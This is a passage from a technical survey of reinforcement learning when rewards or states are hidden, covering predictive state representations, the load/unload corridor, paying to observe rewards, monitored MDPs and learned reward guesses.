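Baisero and Amato examined the *predictive state representation*, the model of predictions that Shaw and colleagues build before they look for hidden states. In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh build it from *tests*, which are sequences of actions and observations like those that Nayebi's agent bets on. A test succeeds if the agent takes the listed actions and gets exactly the listed observations.

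In a known POMDP, each test has an *outcome vector*, which lists its probability of success from each hidden state. A set of *core tests* is a largest possible set in which no test's outcome vector is a weighted sum of the others, and the *rank* is the number of tests in it. Every other test's probability of success is a weighted sum of the core tests' probabilities. The rank can't exceed the number of hidden states, because each outcome vector has only one entry per state.

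One of Littman and colleagues' examples has five squares in a line. The action "float" moves the agent one square left or right with equal probability, but the agent stays where it is if the move would take it off the line. The observation after a float is always 0. The action "reset" moves the agent to the rightmost square, and the observation is 1 only if the agent was already there. The rank is five, so the core tests capture every difference between the squares, although most squares give the same observation after any single action. Distinguishing the two squares furthest from the right-hand end takes three floats followed by a reset.

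Littman and colleagues studied prediction, not control, so they didn't include a reward. Their approach is more general than hidden states for prediction. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) cites a system of rank three that no POMDP with finitely many states can model. For rewards, however, hidden states are more general.

### Which rewards the predictions can express

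Baisero and Amato's accuracy theorem concerns rewards that depend on the hidden state and the action. For each action a, let R_a(s) be the reward for taking it in state s, and let u_1, …, u_k be the outcome vectors of the core tests. A weighted sum of the core tests' probabilities gives the correct expected reward after every history exactly when there are weights w_i for each action such that

R_a(s) = Σ_i w_i · u_i(s) for every state s.

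If the rank equals the number of hidden states, every reward passes. If it is lower, some rewards fail. For each reward that fails, there are two beliefs that give the same probability to every test but different expected rewards, so no formula based on the predictions, linear or not, can give the correct expected reward for both.

The proof assumes only that the agent can reach every state, which isn't quite enough. Suppose a hidden bit never changes and never affects any observation, the reward equals the bit, and the agent gives each value a probability of 1/2. The expected reward is then 1/2 after every history, so the constant 1/2 is accurate even though the reward fails the condition. The theorem is exact if the formula has to work for every starting belief, just as an estimate has to work in every starting state.

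For a known finite POMDP, the same condition determines which reward functions an agent can estimate from some experiment. The argument is short, but Baisero and Amato don't give it.

Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of outcome vectors, Σ_i w_i u_i, where u_i(s) is the probability that test i succeeds from state s. The agent picks test i with probability λ_i, proportional to |w_i|, and runs it. It scores w_i/λ_i if the test succeeds and 0 if it fails. Its expected score from state s is Σ_i λ_i · (w_i/λ_i) · u_i(s), which equals the reward at s.

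Conversely, any experiment of at most n steps that assigns a score v(h) to each history h has an average score that is a weighted sum of outcome vectors. The probability of h from state s is π(h) · u_h(s), where π(h) is the probability that the policy chooses the actions in h and u_h(s) is the success probability of h treated as a test. The average score from s is therefore Σ_h v(h) · π(h) · u_h(s). If the experiment is terminable but has no fixed length, and its scores are bounded, we can cut it off after n steps and let n grow. The averages converge to the reward, and since each average is a weighted sum of the same core vectors, so is the limit.

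In the example with five squares, one reward function gives 1 for the square next to the right-hand end and 0 for the others. Its weights are 2 for "float, then reset and see 1" and −1 for "reset and see 1". The agent runs the longer test with probability 2/3 and scores 3 if it succeeds. Otherwise it runs the shorter test and scores −3 if that succeeds. From the square next to the end, the average score is 2/3 × 1/2 × 3 = 1. From the end, it is 1 − 1 = 0. Neither test can succeed from the other squares, so the average there is also 0.

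The theorem is therefore the column criterion with a column for every possible test. A reward meets this criterion exactly when it depends only on a hidden state's instrumental state and respects mixtures.

### A corridor where the load is invisible

The *load/unload* problem also has five squares in a line, but it has ten states because the agent may or may not be carrying a load, which it can't observe directly. The agent moves left or right without error and sees "loading" at the left end, "unloading" at the right end and "travel" in between. It picks up a load when it acts at the left end without one, and drops the load when it acts at the right end. It earns 1 for each pickup and each drop, but its observations don't include the reward.

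The load never affects what the agent sees. Baisero and Amato find five core tests, each with the same probability of success whether or not the agent has a load:

| Test | Loading end | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Unloading end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, see loading | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, see travel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, see unloading | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, see travel; left, see loading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
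| Left, see travel; right, see travel | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The weighted sums of these rows are exactly the rewards that depend only on position. The actual reward depends on the load, so it is not one of these sums.

Baisero and Amato also prove which expressible reward has the smallest total squared error over the states. Here, that reward averages the loaded and unloaded values on each square. Its weights on the five tests are −½, ½, ½, ½ and −½, which give ½ at either end, whether or not the agent is loaded, and 0 elsewhere. No estimate could have a smaller worst-case error, because an agent at the loading end gets the same predictions whether its true reward is 0 or 1.

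An error of ½ is enough to change which policy is best. Under the true reward, the agent should walk back and forth, earning 1 every four steps. Under the approximation, walking back and forth averages ⅛ per step, while standing at one end and pushing against the wall earns ½. An agent that plans with the approximation therefore walks to one end and stays there, making at most one real pick-up or delivery.

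Once the agent has visited an end, it can work out its load from the rules of the corridor and its memory of which end it visited last. But the predictive state omits this fact because it doesn't help predict any observation, just as Nayebi's betting agent could forget which letter its display had shown.

### How often published problems fail

Sixty of the 63 problems came from *POMDP Example Domains*, an online repository of small problems from the research literature, including mazes, robot navigation maps, a part-painting task and aircraft identification. Baisero and Amato added load/unload, another known problem, heaven/hell, and the line with the reset action. Eight of the 63 problems, or 13%, failed the accuracy condition.

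They then planned policies by *value iteration*, which works out the best action for one remaining step, then two, and so on. This settled within a reasonable time on six of the eight. They ran each policy for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps and scored it with the true reward:

| Problem | Largest error ÷ largest reward | Random actions | Planned from true reward | Planned from approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
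| 4x3 maze | 1.0 | – | – | – |
| Aircraft identification (iff) | 0.75 | – | – | – |
| Heaven/hell | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Line with two goals | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Load/unload | 0.5 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Part painting | 1.33 | −4.2 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Parr and Russell's example | 0.5 | 4.3 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| Stand-tiger | 0.65 | −122.3 | 49.2 | 0.0 |

The corridor result is easy to verify. With the file's discount factor of 0.95, an agent that walks left until it sees the loading end and then stays there earns 0.63 on average over the ten possible starting states, about half of what random actions earn.

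Baisero and Amato call the policies planned from approximate rewards catastrophically suboptimal. That description fits load/unload and heaven/hell. It is also fair for part painting and stand-tiger, where the agent scores 0 instead of a good positive score, although it avoids the heavy losses of acting at random. It doesn't fit Parr and Russell's example, where the agent keeps about four fifths of the advantage that good planning has over random actions. On the line with two goals, every policy scores the same, so the comparison can't show any harm.

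Some of the damage may come from the choice of approximation. In part painting, the largest error is a third bigger than the largest reward, so setting every reward to 0 would have made the largest error smaller. Minimising squared error also gives every state equal weight, including states that a good policy rarely visits. Baisero and Amato acknowledge that reward errors are an imperfect guide to the quality of the resulting policy. A different approximation might have produced better plans on some of these problems, but in the corridor, a reward that ignores the load cannot distinguish a useful visit to an end from a useless one.

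### Adding rewards to the predictions

Earlier researchers often avoided the problem by including the reward in what the agent observes. Baisero and Amato object that this changes the task. If the corridor agent saw its reward, it would learn from a 1 at the loading end that it had arrived empty, so it could test its load after all. Designers also often have the rewards only during training, not when the agent is in use.

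Their remedy is the *reward-predictive state representation*, which keeps the reward hidden from the agent but adds it to the predictions. Each prediction now concerns an *intent*, a test q followed by one final action z. After history h, its value is

r(qz | h) = P(q | h) · R(hq, z),

the probability that the test succeeds times the expected reward for the final action afterwards. An imaginary extra action, which the agent can never take, has a reward of 1 in every state. An intent that ends with this action has the same value as the ordinary test, so one set of predictions covers both observations and rewards.

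In the corridor, the intent "move right, see unloading, then move left" has value 1 on square 4 with a load and 0 there without one. Its prediction therefore shows whether the agent has a load, which none of the ordinary tests could do. The description is longer, however, because working through all the intents gives nine core predictions instead of five, nearly as many as the ten hidden states. On all six problems, the policies planned this way matched those planned from the original POMDP, up to sampling error.

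These predictions come from the POMDP file, which contains the rewards. R(hq, z) is the expected reward given the history, as in the tempting repair of Example 1, so the agent can use it to choose actions but not to find out what the reward is. Baisero and Amato leave learning the core intents from experience to future work. Shaw and colleagues make the related practical complaint that, with ordinary predictive states, changing the goal means learning the model again.

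Suppose an agent has to learn the reward, and the corridor could have either of two reward functions. One is the original. The other gives a reward of 1 for acting at the loading end with a load or at the unloading end without one, so the best policy is to stay at an end and earn 1 per step. The agent sees the same things in both cases, so it must behave the same way. Each reward it earns under the original function takes four steps that give no reward under the other. If its long-run averages are x under the original and y under the other, then 4x + y can be at most 1. The best possible averages are ¼ and 1, so in at least one case the agent loses 0.2 or more per step, however long it runs. A planner that knows which reward function applies loses nothing in the long run, even though it could never test the reward of its starting state.

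### What 63 textbook problems can show

The survey shows that untestable rewards occur in well-known problems that people wrote for other purposes, but it gives little basis for estimating how often they occur elsewhere. The 63 problems weren't drawn at random. If they had been, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 7% to 23%. Many of the results also aren't independent, because the repository contains several versions of the same tiger problem, several building maps and the same querying problem in different sizes. Two of the three problems that Baisero and Amato added failed, compared with 6 of the 60 from the repository.

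It isn't clear whether the share would be higher or lower in larger environments. A robot with a camera gets far more informative observations than "loading", "unloading" and "travel", which should make more rewards testable. But people also care about outcomes that the agent's sensors never detect, such as the life that Alice's donation saves, and someone designing a small test problem has little reason to include many of those.

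The 55 problems that passed may not all be easy to learn either, because the accuracy condition, like the column criterion, doesn't limit how many readings the agent needs.

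## Simulations with learning agents

Unlike the planners in the corridor and the mazes, which read their rewards from a file, a learning agent has to find its rewards by acting. In simulations where agents see their reward only some of the time, many standard learning programs fail, even when every reward is visible somewhere.

### Paying to see the reward

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first a workshop paper in 2016, studies an early version of the problem, in which an agent chooses an action and whether to accept a fixed penalty to see the reward. The reward counts toward the agent's total whether or not the agent sees it. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial where two treatments are cheap but a doctor's evaluation costs £5,000 per patient.

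In a trial like this, the best strategy is to look for a while and then never look again. If the agent skips a look, it learns nothing before the next round and has fewer rounds left to use what it would learn by looking. In partial monitoring, this is called a hard game.

The agent still has to decide when to stop paying for evaluations. Suppose 60 of 100 patients recovered with the first treatment and 55 of 100 with the second. One more evaluation can't change which treatment is ahead, so an agent that values evaluations one at a time stops here, even if thousands of future patients depend on the choice of treatment. Krueger and colleagues instead estimate how many evaluations in a row it would take for the second treatment to catch up. Their formula gives about 50, which would cost £250,000. The agent keeps paying only if this cost is less than a tunable multiple of the loss it expects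 from choosing the leading treatment now. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, this rule never quite beat the best rival, but its performance held up better when the price of an evaluation changed.

When actions move the agent between states, it also has to decide in which states to observe the reward. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so knowing that position's reward couldn't change any decision. In Schulze and Evans's *Late Fork* environment, the agent makes several forced moves before it reaches a choice between two actions, and observing the reward is worth the penalty only at that choice.

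Standard exploration rules never lead an agent to give up reward for a look. An optimistic agent assumes the best about whatever it hasn't tried and plans as if that were known to be true. An agent that uses posterior sampling, which Kosoy's algorithm builds on, plans as if one randomly drawn hypothesis were true. Both agents plan as if they already knew their rewards, so neither has a reason to look. (Kosoy's algorithm avoids this by adding its experiments separately.) An agent that learns the value of each action by trial doesn't learn to look either, because acting and looking always yields less reward than the same action without the look.

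Schulze and Evans's program, BAMCP++, simulates possible futures, including what the agent would learn from each look. This takes a lot of computation, because a look helps only if the agent then uses the result well, and in most simulated futures it doesn't. Even after 100,000 simulations of a problem with two options and 15 rounds, the program wrongly ranked not looking above looking.

BAMCP++ earned 60.2 on average in 25 random environments with five states and three actions, while a simple rule, "look the first N times you try each action", earned 55.7. In a larger environment with ten states and 50 episodes, the simple rule did better, earning 42.9 to BAMCP++'s 32.9. There, BAMCP++ had to search a much larger set of possible futures with the same number of simulations.

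### A monitor between the agent and its reward

Sometimes an agent can't see its reward even if it accepts a penalty to do so, for example because a supervisor has gone home or a sensor covers only part of a room. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model for such cases. The environment has states, actions and rewards. The monitor also has states and actions, may impose a penalty on the agent, and determines at each step whether the agent sees the environment's reward or a blank. The agent sees the states of both and tries to maximise its total reward, including the rewards it doesn't see, minus any penalties.

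*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* sorts these problems by the reward functions that the agent can never tell apart from the true one:

- A problem is *solvable* if some policy is optimal for all of them.
- It is *unsolvable* if no policy is.
- It is *hopeless* if every policy is optimal for at least one of them.

Hopeless problems are an extreme kind of unsolvable problem. A policy that chooses at random among all actions can be optimal only if no action is ever worse than another. So a problem is hopeless exactly when the agent can never rule out that its choices make no difference. If we treat the two hypotheses in Kosoy's Example 1 as two reward functions, the problem is unsolvable but not hopeless, because alternating between the buttons is suboptimal under both. Adding a third hypothesis, under which both buttons are equally good, would make it hopeless.

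An agent can sometimes solve a problem even if it can never see one of the rewards. If that reward belongs to a state that every policy visits exactly once, like the opening position in chess, the agent can ignore it. For simplicity, *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) calls every problem with a never-visible reward unsolvable.

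### How optimism gets stuck

Optimism usually works because experience corrects it. An agent that expects too much from an action tries it, sees a lower reward than it expected and lowers its estimate. If the agent sees a blank instead of the reward, it cannot make this correction.

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, describe a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts near the left end. It can see what a coin is worth only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent starts with the same high estimate for both coins, so it skips the button and takes the nearer coin. Because it can't see the coin's value, it keeps its high estimate and takes the small coin again in every later episode.

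Removing the button's penalty would help here, but not if the agent can never see the reward. Its uncertainty about that reward then never shrinks, and because it is optimistic about uncertain rewards, it keeps going back forever.

Parisi and colleagues separate exploring from earning reward. Their agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, where a state includes the monitor's condition, and picks the least-tried pair as its goal. Let t be the number of steps the agent has taken and N the number of times it has tried the goal pair. If log t divided by N is above a fixed threshold, the agent travels to the goal state and tries the action. Otherwise it takes the action it currently estimates will earn the most reward. With a threshold of 1, after a million steps the agent explores whenever it has tried some pair fewer than 14 times.

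To travel efficiently, the agent learns a separate *successor function* for each pair, which predicts how often it will visit that pair, with later visits counting for less. The agent can always see whether it has reached a goal, so it can learn these functions without seeing any rewards.

Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent tries every pair infinitely often while the share of time it spends exploring shrinks to zero. With 100 pairs, a threshold of 1 and an average of at most 20 steps to reach any goal, the expected share is at most 3% after a million steps. The proof assumes a finite limit on the average number of steps to a goal, so it doesn't cover environments with traps. To learn an optimal policy, the agent must also be able to see every reward under some condition of the monitor.

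The simulations compared the new method with four standard ones in small grid worlds, under five monitors. One monitor hid each nonzero reward half the time. The others penalized the agent for observing rewards, and some also required it to push a button, find the one available expert or enter a correct sequence of actions. Across 100 runs of each combination, only the new method reliably found the best policy under every monitor. Hiding half of the nonzero rewards at random was enough to make the other methods settle on worse policies. The optimistic agent was still the best choice when it could see every reward and its actions had predictable effects.

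### Assuming the worst about what stays hidden

Some rewards may never appear even if the agent visits everything, so the agent has to decide how to treat them. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, assigns the lowest possible value to any reward the agent has never seen, but has the agent look for it again from time to time.

The algorithm starts by separating three kinds of uncertainty. For each action it adds up the following estimate:

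R̃ = R̄ᵉ + βᵉ/√Nᵉ + R̄ᵐ + βᵐ/√Nᵐ + β/√N.

R̄ᵉ is the average environment reward the agent has seen for the action, and R̄ᵐ is the average reward from the monitor, which is negative if the monitor charges a fee. The other terms are optimistic bonuses for uncertainty about the environment's reward, the monitor's reward and where the action leads. The count Nᵉ goes up only when the agent sees the environment's reward. If the agent has tried an action 400 times and seen that reward 16 times, the bonus for where the action leads has shrunk to β/20, but the bonus for the environment's reward is still βᵉ/4 because the agent knows much less about it.

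When Nᵉ is zero, the algorithm replaces the first two terms with the lowest reward the environment could give. This stops the agent from pursuing invisible rewards, but it also makes the agent avoid every action whose reward it hasn't seen, including actions whose rewards it would see if it tried them a few more times.

The algorithm therefore sets aside some episodes purely for looking. In these episodes, the agent ignores the rewards themselves and earns an artificial one for trying actions whose reward it has never seen. The main part of that artificial reward is

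1 − e^(−b/N),

where N is now the number of blanks so far and b sets the level of confidence. With b = 3, this is the highest chance of seeing the reward that would still produce N blanks in a row 5% of the time. It is 0.26 after 10 blanks, 0.03 after 100 and 0.003 after 1,000, so the agent gradually loses interest. In the simulations, the number of looking episodes grew with the logarithm of the total number of episodes.

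Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first bound on how long learning takes in these problems. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of the best worst-case policy at all but a limited number of steps. Apart from constants and logarithms, this number is

|S| · |A| · H / (ε³ · (1 − γ)⁵ · ρ),

where |S| and |A| count the joint states and actions, H is the longest possible episode and ρ is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. If the monitor shows a reward only 5% of the time, the bound is 20 times as large as it would be for certain visibility. They also show, for a simpler problem without states, that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable. The agent can't distinguish a reward that it will never see from one that appears once in a million tries until it has made a very large number of tries.

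The bound is far too large to plan with. At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵ alone multiplies it by ten billion. For the actual runs, Kazemipour and colleagues instead tuned the settings by hand for each environment.

The algorithm did significantly better than directed exploration on 43 of 48 benchmarks from the earlier work, and about equally well on the other five.

They also built a maze called Bottleneck, which contains a treasure worth 1, gold worth 0.1, a snake worth −10, and some squares whose reward the agent can never see. The new algorithm learned to reach the treasure and avoid those squares, even when the monitor showed the other rewards only 5% of the time. In the 5% version, it needed 30% fewer steps on average if it knew from the start how the monitor worked. The directed explorer kept walking onto the squares with unseen rewards, because nothing corrected its random initial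 guesses about them. Kazemipour and colleagues note that starting it with pessimistic guesses would fix this in the long run.

The agent's assumption about the unseen squares in Bottleneck was correct, because they are worth −10, the lowest reward in the maze. The experiment therefore couldn't show how much a wrong assumption would hurt the agent's performance.

### The snake or the treasure

A smaller example from the same paper does show this drawback. An agent can go right, where there is a snake, up, where there is some gold, or left, where there is either a snake or a treasure that it can never see. After enough tries, Monitored MBIE-EB stops going left and takes the gold, even if the treasure is on the left.

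With the rewards from Bottleneck, if the treasure is on the left, an agent that takes the gold earns 0.9 less per episode than one that goes left. If the snake is there, the agent that goes left earns 10.1 less. An agent with a prior would therefore go left only if it were more than 92% sure of the treasure, so assuming the worst seems reasonable.

If the penalty for the snake's bite were only 0.1, the same agent would go left whenever the treasure had a probability above 18%. If the agent were 80% sure of the treasure, assuming the worst would lower its average reward by 0.68 per episode, and no amount of experience would reduce this loss.

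The finite-sample bound doesn't count this loss because it compares the agent with the best worst-case policy, which also takes the gold. The tempting repair of Example 1 hid a loss in the same way. The bound shows that the agent will learn everything the monitor allows it to learn, but not that it will do nearly as well as an agent that knew the true rewards.

The worst case also depends on the lowest possible reward, which the designer sets. Suppose the only way to a treasure worth 1 crosses one unseen square, and the alternative is gold worth 0.1. With a minimum of −0.1, the agent crosses the square, but with a minimum of −10, it takes the gold. The agent can't learn from experience which minimum is right for that square.

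### Filling the gap with a learned guess

People often know the value of an unseen reward because they have seen similar ones. A neural network can also estimate unseen rewards from similar observed ones, and *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* tests this with a robot that waters plants.

The robot moves around a 10-by-10 grid with eight plants. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, and loses 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. There are more than 10¹⁸ possible states, so the robot can't keep a separate count for each. One network learns to predict rewards from the ones the robot has seen, and a second uses those predictions to learn which actions to take.

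In the first experiment, the robot could reveal its reward at any step for a penalty of 0.2. With the reward network, it soon learned to water the plants without revealing the reward. A robot that treated every hidden reward as 0 kept revealing the reward at every step. A third robot discarded the steps with hidden rewards and kept revealing the reward whenever it watered, since it had never learned from a watering with a hidden reward.

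The second experiment made rewards visible only in the left half of the room. The robot learned to water plants in both halves and earned about as much reward in each. This problem is unsolvable by the formal definition, because the robot can't rule out that watering on the right is harmful. It succeeded because plants on the right looked like plants on the left and had the same rewards.

The third experiment added cacti to the right half only, and watering one reduced the reward by 1. The network's input distinguished cacti from other plants, but the robot had never seen a reward for watering one. It watered them about as often as it watered the ordinary plants there.

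The robot used the same method in the second and third experiments, and it could not have predicted from its observations that the method would work in one and fail in the other. It saw rewards only in the left half, so its observations would have been the same whatever the rewards on the right were. Its guess about the right half therefore depends on the assumption that similar-looking situations have similar rewards, and on which situations the network represents as similar. The robot could test the assumption if it could carry a cactus into the left half and water it there, but this environment doesn't allow that.

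To address this, the study makes the robot cautious where its guesses are unreliable. It trains 500 reward networks on the same data from different random starting points. It then repeatedly draws ten of them and improves the policy according to the five that rate it lowest, or only the lowest one. This time the left half contained both ordinary plants and cacti, and the right half also contained new kinds of plant.

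With a single reward network, the robot watered one new kind 4.0 times per episode (95% interval 0.8 to 8.0), compared with 3.3 times for ordinary plants on the left. It probably did so because the new kind's code happened to be the exact opposite of the code for a cactus. The cautious policies reduced these waterings to about 0.8 per episode and watered ordinary plants on both sides more often.

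This helps when the networks disagree, but they all learned from the same half of the room, so they can all make the same mistake. If an ordinary-looking plant on the right had a disease that made watering harmful, all 500 networks would probably recommend watering it. The experiment also measured how often the robot watered the new plants, and fewer waterings are an improvement only if those plants didn't need the water.

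### Reward without knowledge of the state

In the monitored problems, the agent sees the state but has trouble seeing the reward. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, July 2026) covers the opposite case, in which the agent sees its reward at the end of every training episode but never sees the state. Allchin tests whether an agent that learns to earn the reward also learns the state.

Each task is a *finite automaton*, a machine with a few states that moves from one to another as it reads symbols. At each step, the agent chooses the next symbol with probability 1/2, and otherwise the symbol is random. The agent sees every symbol but not the machine's state, and it gets a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state and 0 if it doesn't. The symbols so far determine the state, so an agent that learned the machine's rules and had enough memory could always work out the state.

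The simplest counting task is parity, where the agent succeeds if the number of 1s is even at the end. If the agent controls the last symbol and knows the parity so far, it always succeeds. If the last symbol is random, it succeeds half the time whatever it knows. The agent controls the last symbol half the time, so the best possible success rate is 0.75. Allchin divides each agent's success rate by the best possible one. Random play succeeds half the time, so it scores 0.67.

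He measures knowledge of the state separately with a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the true state from the network's internal activity. The probe's score is its accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. He also trains the same type of network directly on the correct states. It learns them perfectly, so a later failure can't be due to a lack of capacity.

The main series of tasks uses a counter. The machine treats the symbols so far as a binary number and keeps its remainder after division by k, and the agent succeeds if the final remainder is 0. These are the averages over five runs:

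| k | Score | Probe result | Probe result as a share of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

The reference network also received the correct states during training. With k = 2, the agent only has to remember the last symbol, because a binary number is even when it ends in 0. For larger k, it has to keep a running count. The decline is uneven and the results vary a lot between runs, but at k = 11 the agent learned less than a third of what the reference network did and scored 0.43 lower.

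Allchin offers a possible explanation, based on parity, for why reward may fail to teach the state. Once a random symbol has appeared, odd and even are equally likely, whatever the agent chose earlier. An early choice therefore affects the average reward only if the agent already keeps count and reacts to later symbols. This means the agent must already be able to count to get the feedback it needs to learn counting. With five times the training, a weaker training method still did no better than random play on parity, but its score on the counter with k = 3 rose from 0.51 to 0.95.

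Allchin then tested 153 new, randomly generated machines. In 103 of them, no symbol takes two different states to the same state, so the machine never loses information about its earlier states. The agents failed to learn the state in 86 of these 103 machines, but failed in only 20 of the other 50.

However, agents that failed to learn the state usually earned little reward too. Their median score in those 106 cases was 0.48, and only two reached 0.85, so high reward without knowledge of the state was possible but rare in this population. A low score can mean that the agent had trouble using what it knew about the state, or that it never learned the state. On a task where the last four symbols had to be 1000, the agent scored 0.41 although the probe could read the state well (0.62). On a task based on product barcodes, the agent scored about 0.18 and the probe found almost nothing.

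With k = 5, Allchin added a signal that showed the true state 10% of the time and a random symbol otherwise. This raised the agent's score from 0.72 in the table to 0.90, and its probe result from 0.24 to 0.38. The original symbols already contained enough information to work out the state, but the agent learned it much better when some observations showed it directly.

### What a false reading would do

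All the monitored problems assume a "truthful" monitor, which shows either the correct reward or a blank. Kazemipour and colleagues make this assumption to exclude cases such as a monitor that always shows 0. Everitt and colleagues' work on corrupted reward channels explains why some such assumption is necessary, but this one is very strong, and Monitored MBIE-EB depends on it heavily.

The algorithm assumes the worst only about rewards it has never seen, so a broken sensor that shows a false reward can do more harm than one that shows nothing. Suppose one of the unseen squares in Bottleneck, worth −10, started to display a false 0. After a single reading, the agent would replace its pessimistic value with 0 plus a bonus for uncertainty. Each further reading would make it more confident, and it would cross the square whenever that was the shortest way to the treasure.

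The monitored problems also leave out the kind of experiment that Kosoy's theory is about. A successful look shows the agent the reward, so it never has to estimate the reward from several steps of observation. Looking can carry a penalty, but the monitor can't change the environment, so looking never destroys what it reveals. In Allchin's tasks the state is hidden, but the reward is always visible during training. None of these agents has to deal with both a hidden state and a hidden reward, as Clippy does.
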